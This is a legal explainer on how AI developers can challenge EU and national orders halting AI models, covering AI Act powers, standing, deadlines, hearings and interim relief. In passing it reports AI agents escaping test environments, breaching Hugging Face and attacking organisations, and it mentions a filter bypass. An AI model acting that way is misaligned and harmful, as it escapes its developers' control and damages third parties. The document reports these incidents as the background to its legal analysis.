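# Judicial review and fundamental-rights challenges to emergency halts of AI development in Europe

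## What a halt order is and which law governs it

A halt order is a binding order from a public authority to stop or pause the training, release or operation of an AI model. The authority might forbid a developer to launch a model, make it withdraw one that customers already use, or tell it to stop a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities. The developer's main way to challenge the order is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful rather than whether it was wise.

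The legal basis of a halt order determines what the authority had to show before acting, which court hears the challenge, and which rights the developer can invoke. The European Union has a power over models on its market but no general power to stop AI development. National regulators have their own powers, and each government has whatever powers its emergency and security laws provide.

### Who can issue one

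Legislators wrote only one of these powers specifically for large AI models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, holds it. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Such models must have "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, according to the unofficial copy of the Act archived as AGORA's *EU AI Act*. The large models behind ChatGPT and Claude clearly qualify. Providers of the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk", have additional duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the risks these providers must address.

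National regulators have a smaller role. They enforce the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices, but the AI Office supervises any system whose provider also built the underlying model. A French or Polish AI regulator therefore has little power under those rules over a frontier developer's own chatbot. Other laws may give national regulators more power. Data protection authorities, for example, can restrict the processing of personal data. On 30 March 2023, the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after changing its privacy information and adding age checks.

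Governments can also turn to emergency and security laws. The AI Act does not affect the member states' competence over national security, so a government that sees a model as a security threat can act under its own statutes. These differ from state to state, and a government might have to apply a law written for epidemics or espionage to a data centre. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has its own emergency powers.

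### Article 93 step by step

The Commission normally investigates before using its power to restrict a model under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can first demand documents and information under Article 91, then evaluate the model under Article 92. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* explains that the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the AI Office's access may include source code, the hosting infrastructure and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

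Next comes the request for measures. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of all providers, such as documentation and a copyright policy;
- implement mitigation measures, where an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
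- restrict the making available of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Mitigation is the only listed measure that expressly depends on a prior evaluation. Withdrawal and recall are the harshest measures, but they need only be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could argue that it may withdraw a model without evaluating it first. A developer would answer that removing a model can hardly be necessary when nobody has tested it and milder mitigation is still available.

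The Act also doesn't define withdrawal or recall for models. It defines them only for AI systems, meaning finished applications. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from being made available on the market. Recalling it means getting it back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a model that customers use over the internet, withdrawal would presumably end new supply and recall would cut off existing users, but a court might have to decide this.

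Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, but the provider has no right to one under this provision. During the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Both sides have reasons to prefer this outcome, because the model stays on the market on terms the provider helped to write and the Commission obtains enforceable commitments without having to defend its evidence in court. The Commission can reopen the proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or the systemic risk changes significantly.

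Article 93 uses the word "request", and lawyers can dispute whether a developer may challenge a request in court. But a developer that does not comply can be fined under Article 101 of the Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, contains a faster route. Before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission may order interim measures "by decision", including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and there must be a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that a breach appears on the face of the evidence. The Commission does not need to carry out an evaluation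 or hold a structured dialogue first. The regulation gives a provider facing a fine at least 21 days to comment in writing on the preliminary findings, but it sets no equivalent period for interim measures.

A developer would probably challenge the legal basis for this route. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, and the regulation's declared subject is the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. A power to bar a model from the market is arguably much more than a procedural arrangement. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models, and that the regulation only sets out how it acts in urgent cases.

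### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, during a controversy about escaped AI agents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had reported that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

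*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that at the end of August the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 providers, mainly firms with which it had no informal contact, and that the tone then sharpened. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

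The requests reached the two companies in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no withdrawal, recall or interim measure against OpenAI or Anthropic, so the EU courts had had no such order to review. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. National orders are harder to trace across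 27 legal systems, but no court challenge to a national halt of a frontier model has become widely known, and Italy's restriction on ChatGPT ended within a month when the company made changes. Any prediction of how a European court would treat a halt order therefore rests on the text of the law and on cases about other subjects.

### Models still in training or testing

The summer's incidents exposed a weakness in the Commission's position because they happened during tests. Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the exclusion to product-oriented work, according to the text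 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The lawyers whose view Constantin reports think the Act does not cover testing.

The Commission has several possible answers. One is that Article 2(8) ends with an exception for testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and a model meant to stay inside a simulation fits that definition badly.

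Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply before a model is released, once a company deploys a system internally or people in the EU use its output. The definition of "putting into service" supports this argument because it includes supply "for own use in the Union". If a laboratory's engineers rely on an unreleased model for their daily work, that use is hard to describe as mere testing. The argument is weaker because this definition, too, concerns systems and not models.

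The Commission can also rely on the duties of companies that already sell a model in the EU. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers support a broad view of those duties, because under them a model's life cycle starts with its large pre-training run. Guidelines do not bind the courts, though. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) had already described doubts about the development phase before the first duties of model providers took effect.

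On balance, the text favours the developer on training. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all presuppose a product that is on the market or about to be. "Mitigation measures" could conceivably include a pause in training, but only for a model that the Act covers. A Commission request to stop training a model that the company has never offered in the EU would have a weak legal basis. An authority that wanted to stop a training run would do better to rely on national law.

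### The US directive of June 2026

A government has already forced a frontier model off the market, though not in Europe. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5.

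*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models by any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. European customers therefore lost a service through a decision that they could not have contested in a European court.

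The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". A developer challenging a halt in a European court would make similar arguments that the evidence was weak, the halt brought no real gain in safety, and its legal basis was unclear.

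No judge had to weigh them. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, the government allowed access to return in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. A technical repair may end a halt faster than a lawsuit, but it leaves the legal question open for the next order. The terms of the return were also improvised. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding stopping requirements, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

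### The courts and the rights they apply

A developer that goes to court in Europe has to file in the right court. The EU courts sit in Luxembourg and review the acts of EU institutions. A company can ask them to declare a Commission decision void by bringing a direct action, called an action for annulment, under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The case starts in the General Court, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

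National courts review the orders of national authorities. If a case depends on EU law, the national court can ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling on what that law means or whether an EU act is valid. The national court then applies the ruling and decides the case. It cannot declare an EU act invalid by itself.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and includes the United Kingdom. The court hears complaints against states, normally after the applicant has tried every effective remedy in that state. It can find a violation and award compensation, but it does not annul a halt order. A developer cannot bring a complaint there against the Commission, because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

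The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union is part of EU law. It always binds the EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty between states and applies to a state's measures whether or not EU law is involved. Many Charter rights correspond to Convention rights. These have the same meaning and scope as in the Convention, though EU law may give more protection.

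For a company, the most important difference between the Charter and the Convention is that Article 16 of the Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business, while the Convention has no equivalent. Under the Convention, a developer would usually have to present its loss as an interference with its "possessions", which Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 protects. National constitutions add further rights in the national courts.

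### A worked example

A hypothetical dispute illustrates these differences. A US group with €20 billion in annual turnover offers an AI model in the EU and runs a training cluster in Germany. It receives one of two orders.

| | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | European Commission | A German authority |
| Legal basis | Article 93 of the AI Act | An emergency statute, assumed for the example |
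| Effect | Withdraws the group's model from the EU market | Stops a training run on the German cluster |
| Where a challenge starts | General Court, Luxembourg | A German administrative court |
| Main source of rights | The Charter | The German constitution and the Convention; the Charter only if the order falls within EU law |
| Duration and cost | 90 days at €3 million a day | 90 days at €3 million a day |

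Either order costs the group €270 million, or 1.35% of its yearly turnover. The maximum fine under the AI Act for a group of this size would be €600 million, and a halt costing €3 million a day would take 200 days to reach that amount. If the halt ended after 19 days, as the American one did, it would cost €57 million.

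## Choosing the court and getting the case heard

A developer can lose its challenge to a halt order before any judge looks at the evidence if it sues in the wrong court, misses the deadline or challenges a document with no binding effect. The Commission and the member states share enforcement of the AI Act, as Marcelin notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), so the developer's lawyers first check which authority issued the order, because that determines whether the case belongs in the EU courts or a national court.

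### Suing in Luxembourg

Article 263 TFEU gives a company two months to bring an action for annulment. If the Commission sends an order to a developer, the two months run from the day the developer receives it. The General Court's rules add ten days for distance, wherever the company is based, so a developer that received an order on 1 March 2027 would have until 11 May. The court rejects a late action, however strong, except in narrow cases of unforeseeable circumstances or force majeure.

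The company to which the Commission addressed the decision can sue without proving any special interest, and it need not be European. Anyone else must normally show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Direct concern means the decision itself changes the person's legal position and leaves no discretion to those who carry it out. Individual concern is much harder to show, and this requirement matters mostly for customers and cloud hosts.

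The act must also be binding. In the leading case, the Commission's competition department wrote to IBM in December 1980 to announce a formal proceeding and the Commission's conclusion, on the information it then had, that IBM held a dominant position (Slynn, *Opinion of Advocate General Sir Gordon Slynn*, 1981). IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul the letter. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81* (1981) held that a company can challenge any measure whose binding legal effects alter its interests by "bringing about a distinct change in his legal position". The letter failed this test because it was only a preparatory step, and IBM could raise its objections against the final decision.

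The European Court of Justice applied the same test in *Jean-Marc Bosman v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), where the Commission had merely taken note of what a private association planned to do. Bosman could neither have this annulled nor claim damages for it. The AI Office's informal contacts with developers would probably be treated the same way. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's preferred first tool, and a remark made in such a dialogue is not binding, however threatening it is.

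### Whether an Article 93 request is binding

The Commission can argue that there is nothing to annul, because its main power to withdraw a model is a power to "request" withdrawal. The text published by the AI Act Service Desk uses "request" in the first paragraph of Article 93 but "by decision" in the third, where the Commission makes a provider's commitments binding. This difference suggests that the drafters did not intend a request to be binding. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a copy of the relevant part of the Act's preamble, likewise provides for court review of all "decisions" without mentioning requests. On this view, a request resembles the letter to IBM, and the developer's legal position changes only if the Commission later fines it. The developer gets a hearing before any fine and can challenge the fine in a court with "unlimited jurisdiction", meaning that the judges may cancel,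 reduce or increase it.

The developer has the better reply because, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, failure to comply with a requested measure is itself a ground for a fine. A developer that had met all its other duties could still be fined up to 3% of its turnover for ignoring the request. The request therefore creates a new duty, whereas IBM's letter only opened a procedure. Recital 164, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), supports this reading because it describes the Act's obligations as "enforceable" through requests, including requests to withdraw a model. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 also refers to "a decision requesting access" to a model, so the word "request" does not rule out a binding decision.

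The Commission's view also faces a practical objection. A developer that obeyed the request would never be fined and so would have nothing to challenge. It could reach a judge only by disobeying. The group in the worked example would have to risk a fine of up to €600 million to avoid a loss of €270 million. The Charter guarantees an effective remedy, and EU judges are reluctant to make a company break the law to get one.

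A recent ruling strengthens the developer's case. The European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national privacy regulators, had instructed the Irish regulator to find further breaches by WhatsApp and to reconsider its fines. The Irish regulator then fined the company €225 million. WhatsApp sued the Board, but the General Court rejected the action in December 2022, holding that the instruction was only an intermediate act. The higher court reversed the General Court's order in February 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). It held that the Board had definitively fixed its position and left the Irish regulator no freedom to change the result, so WhatsApp could sue the Board even though the Irish regulator had imposed the fine.

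A formal request that names the model, the measure and a deadline would probably pass this test, while a letter inviting a company to consider withdrawal would not. No court has yet ruled on Article 93, so a cautious developer would sue within two months of the request instead of waiting for a fine. If it waited and a court later held that the request had been binding, the time for challenging the request would have passed, and the developer could no longer dispute the withdrawal itself. An unnecessary lawsuit would do it far less harm, though the case may be slow. WhatsApp spent more than four years establishing only that the court had to hear its case.

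Interim measures under the implementing regulation avoid the problem, because the Commission orders them "by decision".

### Customers and cloud hosts

A withdrawal also hurts businesses that built products on the model and companies that rent out the computers it runs on. They rarely have standing in Luxembourg because of a 1963 case in which Plaumann, a Hamburg importer, challenged a Commission decision refusing to let Germany lower its import duty on clementines. Under the test in *Plaumann & Co. v Commission of the European Economic Community*, from CVCE, a Luxembourg archive on European integration, an applicant can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it affects them through "certain attributes which are peculiar to them" or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Plaumann failed because anyone could start importing clementines, just as anyone can subscribe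 to an AI model.

Existing customers have a somewhat better argument. In *Toepfer* (1965), the Court allowed grain importers to sue because the measure affected only those who had applied for a licence on a single day. Their number and identity were already "fixed and ascertainable" when the Commission acted (CVCE's copy of the judgment). A hospital group with a signed contract for the withdrawn model could argue that it also belongs to a closed group. But under later cases, belonging to such a group is not enough. In *Piraiki-Patraiki* (1985), the Court accepted exporters with existing contracts partly because the Commission had a legal duty to consider their situation before acting. Article 93 imposes no express duty to consider a provider's customers.

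A cloud host that loses only rental income is in an even weaker position than a customer, because an economic loss does not change its legal position. Customers and hosts can both apply to intervene in the developer's case, where they may support its claim but not bring their own. An intervening customer could give the judges evidence of disruption.

A host may find it easier to sue under national procedure. If an authority orders the owner of a data centre to cut power to a training cluster, the owner is an addressee and can sue in its own name. The developer renting the cluster would have to show that the order also interferes with its own rights.

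### National orders and questions of EU law

National law determines who may challenge a national order and by when. The deadline, normally one month in Germany, can be shorter than in Luxembourg. If the claim rests on EU law, the national rules must not treat it worse than a similar domestic claim or make it practically impossible to pursue.

Under Article 267 TFEU, most national courts may choose whether to ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling on what EU law means. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed must ask, unless the question is irrelevant, the Court of Justice has already settled it, or the answer is obvious. The parties can propose a question but cannot force a lower court to refer it.

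The rule is stricter for doubts about the validity of an EU act. In *Foto-Frost* (1987), a Hamburg court thought that the Commission had wrongly required a company to pay customs duties on imported binoculars, and asked whether it could disregard the decision. The Court of Justice answered that national courts may uphold EU acts but may not declare them invalid, because otherwise the same act could be void in one member state and in force in another. The treaties also give the EU courts the power to annul EU acts, and the institution that adopted an act can defend it there.

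If a German authority bans a model because the Commission has decided that it is dangerous, a German court can strike down the ban for defects in the ban itself, such as the lack of a hearing. If the court suspects that the Commission's decision is unlawful, it must refer that question to the Court of Justice. The developer cannot use this route to make up for missing the deadline to challenge the decision directly. In *TWD* (1994), the Court refused to let a company attack a Commission decision through a national court when the company could undoubtedly have challenged it directly but had not done so.

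Sometimes a developer has to sue in both courts at once. Wilson Sonsini's *Court of Justice of the European Union confirms judicial review* (2026) predicts "dual-track litigation" after the WhatsApp ruling, with one case in the General Court against the Board's decision and another in a national court against the regulator's. An order halting a chatbot on privacy grounds could lead to both cases if regulators in several states disagreed and the Board had to decide.

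### Emergency regulations of the Council

Governments could also act together through the Council, which consists of national ministers. Article 122(1) TFEU lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when there are severe difficulties in the supply of certain products. The European Parliament has no vote on these measures. The Council used this power during the 2022 energy crisis and might try to use it to pause large training runs across the Union.

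A developer would find such a regulation harder to challenge than an order that names the developer. The Treaty relaxes the Plaumann test for a "regulatory act" that directly concerns the applicant and needs no implementing measures. But in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013) the Court of Justice excluded legislative acts from that category, so the Council would have an incentive to call its regulation legislative.

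It could cite a General Court judgment of 12 November 2025, discussed in Richelle and Bertram's *Environmental Justice in Times of Emergency* (2026). Two environmental groups had asked the Council to review its emergency regulation on permits for renewable energy. The court held that the Council could refuse because it had acted in a legislative capacity, and pointed to the Council's broad discretion and the political context of the measure. Richelle and Bertram find this reasoning unconvincing because the elected Parliament had no part in the regulation.

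The judgment should not stop a developer from seeking annulment. It concerns special rules on access to justice in environmental matters, and the General Court stressed that "legislation" has an independent meaning there. In an action for annulment, whether an act is legislative depends on the procedure the Council used to adopt it, and Article 122 does not prescribe a legislative procedure. Implementing measures are a more serious obstacle. If the regulation required national authorities to issue the halt orders, the developer would have to sue in a national court and seek a preliminary reference to the Court of Justice.

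A developer could dispute the validity of a halt under Article 122 by arguing that fear of a dangerous model has little to do with the economic situation. The Council would rely on its discretion and on the damage that a large cyber incident could do to supply. The environmental groups also argued that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis for the energy regulation, but the General Court dismissed their case without deciding the point. The regulation had expired on 30 June 2025, more than four months before the judgment.

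### Conditions for going to Strasbourg

A developer can complain to the European Court of Human Rights only after exhausting its national remedies. In Germany these normally include a complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court. The developer must have raised the substance of its Convention complaint in the national courts. It then has four months from the final national decision to apply; the limit was six months until February 2022.

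Companies can apply, but the applicant must itself be a victim of the violation. The company whose operations the state stopped should bring the case, because the Court rarely lets shareholders complain about harm to a company that can bring its own complaint.

### Lack of competence and inadequate reasons

Once the case is admissible, procedural grounds are often the easiest to win on, because the judges only have to decide whether the authority had the power to act and followed the rules, not whether the model is dangerous.

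Lack of competence means that the authority had no power to adopt the measure. National courts annulled some pandemic orders for this reason. A developer could argue against the Commission that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) singles out this issue in the dispute over escaped agents. The developer could also argue that the Act allows the Commission to adopt only procedural rules, and that the power to order interim measures goes beyond them. The deadline for challenging the implementing regulation directly passed in October 2026, but Article 277 TFEU still allows a developer that challenges an individual interim measure to argue that the regulation behind it is invalid.

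Inadequate reasons are a more common defect. Article 296 TFEU requires every EU act to state its reasons, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026) shows that insufficient reasoning can contribute to an annulment. In September 2023 the Commission designated Meta as a "gatekeeper", a status with extra duties under the Digital Markets Act, for several services including Marketplace and Messenger. Five weeks earlier, Meta had limited how many listings each Marketplace user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. The Commission relied on data from the previous three years and did not analyse the change. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the Marketplace designation for this error of law and for insufficient reasoning, but upheld the Messenger designation.

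The ruling would help a developer that repairs its model just before an order arrives. EU judges assess legality on the facts at the time of the decision, so the Commission would have to explain why the new filter does not solve the problem. A filter installed a week after the order gives the developer grounds to ask for the order to be lifted, but does not make the order unlawful.

### The right to be heard in an emergency

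The Charter gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. Article 94 of the Act also applies a more detailed rule from EU product-safety law, Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), to providers of AI models. Under this rule, the authority must give the provider at least 10 working days to comment before it takes a measure. It must also state the "exact grounds" of the measure, communicate it without delay and explain the available remedies and time limits.

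The authority may act without first hearing the company if urgency makes a prior hearing impossible. The urgency must concern health, safety or another public interest that the relevant law protects. The authority must hear the company as soon as possible after acting, and promptly review the measure. These rules also fill the gap that the implementing regulation leaves for interim measures.

Developers and the Commission will often dispute whether urgency excuses the Commission from holding any hearing at all. If attackers are using a model to break into hospitals, two weeks is too long to wait. But a call to the developer takes an hour and may reveal that the developer can block the attack on its own. Article 18 does not expressly provide for a shortened hearing. A developer could argue that the Charter requires one whenever there is time for it, and that the Commission cannot claim urgency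 after studying the same incident for months. Even if the court agrees, it will annul the measure for a missed hearing only if the procedure might have ended differently. The developer should therefore set out what it would have told the Commission and support this with test results from the time.

In October 2023 the European Data Protection Board, acting on an urgent request from Norway, ordered a Europe-wide stop to certain of Meta's data processing for targeted advertising. The General Court heard Meta's challenge on 5 March 2026, more than two years after the order (Newman, 2026, *Meta Platforms asks EU court to annul 'urgent' decision*). Meta's lawyers argued that the company had no meaningful chance to respond, and that a permanent ban needs strict scrutiny even if regulators adopt it under an urgent procedure (Courthouse News, *Meta battles EU regulators over emergency order on targeted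 ads*). The Board replied that it had to stop a long-running breach affecting millions of users. The judges reserved their ruling after asking how closely they should review an emergency decision by a specialised body.

### Access to the file and secret evidence

A developer can answer the evidence only if it knows what the evidence is. The European Commission's implementing regulation covers this for proceedings that may lead to a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and contains these rules:

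- The developer's comments on the preliminary findings may fill no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The minimum of 21 days for writing them was only 14 in the earlier draft, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.
- The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see unredacted documents.
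- Internal Commission documents and correspondence with the scientific panel or national authorities stay outside the file, although the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.
- The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and that period stops running while a challenge to its decision is before the EU courts.

These rules leave a gap for halt orders, because file access starts only with the preliminary findings and a withdrawal request or an interim measure may come earlier. The developer would then have to rely directly on the Charter's right of access to the file. The rules also let only outside experts see the unredacted evidence, which excludes the company's own engineers, who are best placed to spot a faulty test.

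The Commission has drafted a second regulation for finished AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission consulted on the draft from 12 October to 9 November 2026 and planned to adopt it before the end of the year. This regulation too would give mainly outside advisers access to the file. The amended AI Act provides for formal "non-compliance decisions" against these systems, so the dispute over whether a request is binding should matter less for them.

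In a security case, the authority may want to withhold evidence altogether. Publishing a method that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen, for example, could cause the harm that the order is meant to prevent. The Court of Justice set the main limits on withholding evidence in two judgments of 2013. *Kadi II* concerned a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because the United Nations listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The Court held that EU judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons is specific enough, is supported by evidence and justifies the measure by itself. If security prevents disclosure to the person concerned, the judges may examine the material themselves and consider whether that person can be given a summary instead. If the authority refuses to show the judges the material, they must decide without it. The Court found that none of the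 allegations against Kadi met the test.

In *ZZ*, the United Kingdom had refused to admit a man with French and Algerian nationality, relying on evidence that a tribunal heard in closed session. The Court allowed a state to keep evidence secret only where security requires it, and the person must always learn the essence of the grounds. By analogy, an authority might withhold the exact prompts that defeated a model's filters, but it should still tell the developer which dangerous ability it found and in which version of the model. *ZZ* binds a national authority only where EU law applies, so a purely domestic halt order would fall under national rules and the Convention.

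### Orders A and B

Suppose that the group in the worked example receives either order on 1 March 2027.

| | Order A (Commission) | Order B (German authority) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | The provider named in the request | The company that runs the cluster |
| Where | General Court | German administrative court |
| Deadline | 11 May 2027 | Normally 1 April 2027, for an administrative objection or, where none is required, a lawsuit |
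| Cost of the halt by then | €213 million | €93 million |
| Main preliminary dispute | Whether a "request" is binding | Whether the statute covers AI training |
| Possible later stage | Appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law | German appeals, the Federal Constitutional Court, then Strasbourg |

To challenge order A, the group should argue that the request is binding and contest its content in the same application. If the Commission skipped the 10 working days for comments, it will have to show why the case was so urgent.

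The choice of claimant matters in a challenge to order B. The German constitution extends most of its basic rights only to domestic companies, though the Federal Constitutional Court has extended them to companies from other EU states. In 2018 the court refused to hear a complaint from Jones Day, an American law firm, about a search of its Munich office, because the firm was not a domestic legal person. The US parent should therefore sue through a German or other EU subsidiary if that subsidiary runs the cluster. If the parent runs it directly, it can still invoke the Convention, which protects companies regardless of nationality, and argue in the administrative court that the statute gave the authority no power to stop a training run.

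## Asking the EU courts to suspend an order

Under Article 278 TFEU, an action to annul an EU act does not suspend it, but the court may suspend the act if it considers that the circumstances require it. Article 279 lets the court prescribe any other interim measure it finds necessary. A developer that challenges a Commission order to withdraw its model must keep the model off the EU market until the judges rule, which can take years, unless it obtains interim relief. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the president of the EU General Court explained that EU acts are presumed lawful, so a judge may suspend one only exceptionally.

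### Making the application

The president of the General Court decides the application alone, often without a hearing. The developer must show a prima facie case and urgency, and the president also weighs the developer's interests against those the order protects. The application fails if the developer loses on any of these three points, which the president may consider in any order.

The developer files the request as a separate document once it has brought its action for annulment. Amazon, for example, sued the Commission on 5 July 2023 and applied for suspension the next day. The application must contain all the evidence available at the time, except in unusual cases, according to *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024). If a developer promises to send its test results later, the president may decide before they arrive.

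An AI developer should also request any fallback options when it first applies to the General Court. When Amazon's case reached the Court of Justice, Amazon asked for 28 days to comply if it lost. The court refused to consider the request because Amazon had not made it in the General Court. A developer might ask for full suspension and, failing that, for permission to keep serving existing business customers or to keep the model online behind a stricter filter.

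In very urgent cases, the president can suspend an order before the other side has replied. Amazon obtained such a provisional suspension on 28 July 2023, 22 days after it applied, and the suspension lasted until the president ruled on the application in September. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this power as a precaution for only the time needed to hear both parties. A judge who has heard only the developer would probably hesitate to put a model back online when the Commission considers it dangerous, unless the developer offered safeguards.

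A developer that wins a suspension can lose it on appeal because of the judge's procedural error. In Amazon's case, the president of the General Court asked Amazon for more information on one issue, relied on its answer and refused to let the Commission respond. The Court of Justice set the suspension aside for that reason and then decided the application itself.

### The prima facie case

This condition is comparatively easy to meet, because the developer needs only one argument that does not look unfounded. An argument that raises a complex legal question with no obvious answer is enough, because the judge hearing the application leaves such questions to the judges who will decide the main case.

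Amazon's dispute arose under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. The Commission had designated Amazon's shop a "very large online platform", which required Amazon to publish a searchable register of its advertisements, showing who had placed each one, how long it ran and how many people it reached. Amazon argued that this duty infringed its Charter rights to confidentiality and to conduct a business. The Commission replied that most of the information was already public, and that Amazon could not contest the register rule by challenging its designation. The vice-president of the Court of Justice found neither question easy enough to settle at the interim stage, so Amazon had a prima facie case.

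A developer challenging a withdrawal under Article 93 of the AI Act would probably pass this test too, since no court has interpreted that provision. The disputes over a missed hearing, models still in testing and the legal basis of the implementing regulation all raise questions of this kind. But a judge will not suspend a measure that the applicant manifestly cannot challenge, so the developer would also have to show at this early stage that the Commission's request is arguably binding.

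### Why losing money is rarely urgent

Many applicants fail to show urgency because they must prove that they will probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. A financial loss, however large, normally fails this test because the company can claim damages from the EU if the court annuls the order.

A developer cannot have an order suspended merely because a later claim for damages might fail. The EU pays damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law, so a developer could get the order annulled and still recover nothing. But the Court of Justice of the European Union held in Amazon's case that later compensation is always uncertain and that interim proceedings do not exist to remove that uncertainty. Court presidents routinely apply this rule. In *Spain v Commission* (2025), an EU General Court case about coach and bus services, the application failed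 because the loss was compensable or hypothetical.

A financial loss can still be urgent if it threatens the company's survival before judgment. The president considers the finances of the company's whole group, since a rich parent can usually keep a subsidiary alive. A developer therefore can't establish urgency just by suing through a small European subsidiary that has little money.

A large loss of market share may also qualify, again judged against the size of the company and its group. But the company must show that structural or legal obstacles would stop it from winning back a significant part of that share after an annulment. Amazon submitted an expert opinion that sellers who left its shop might get used to another platform and stay there. The vice-president dismissed this as a hypothesis because the expert had neither estimated its likelihood nor supported it with evidence.

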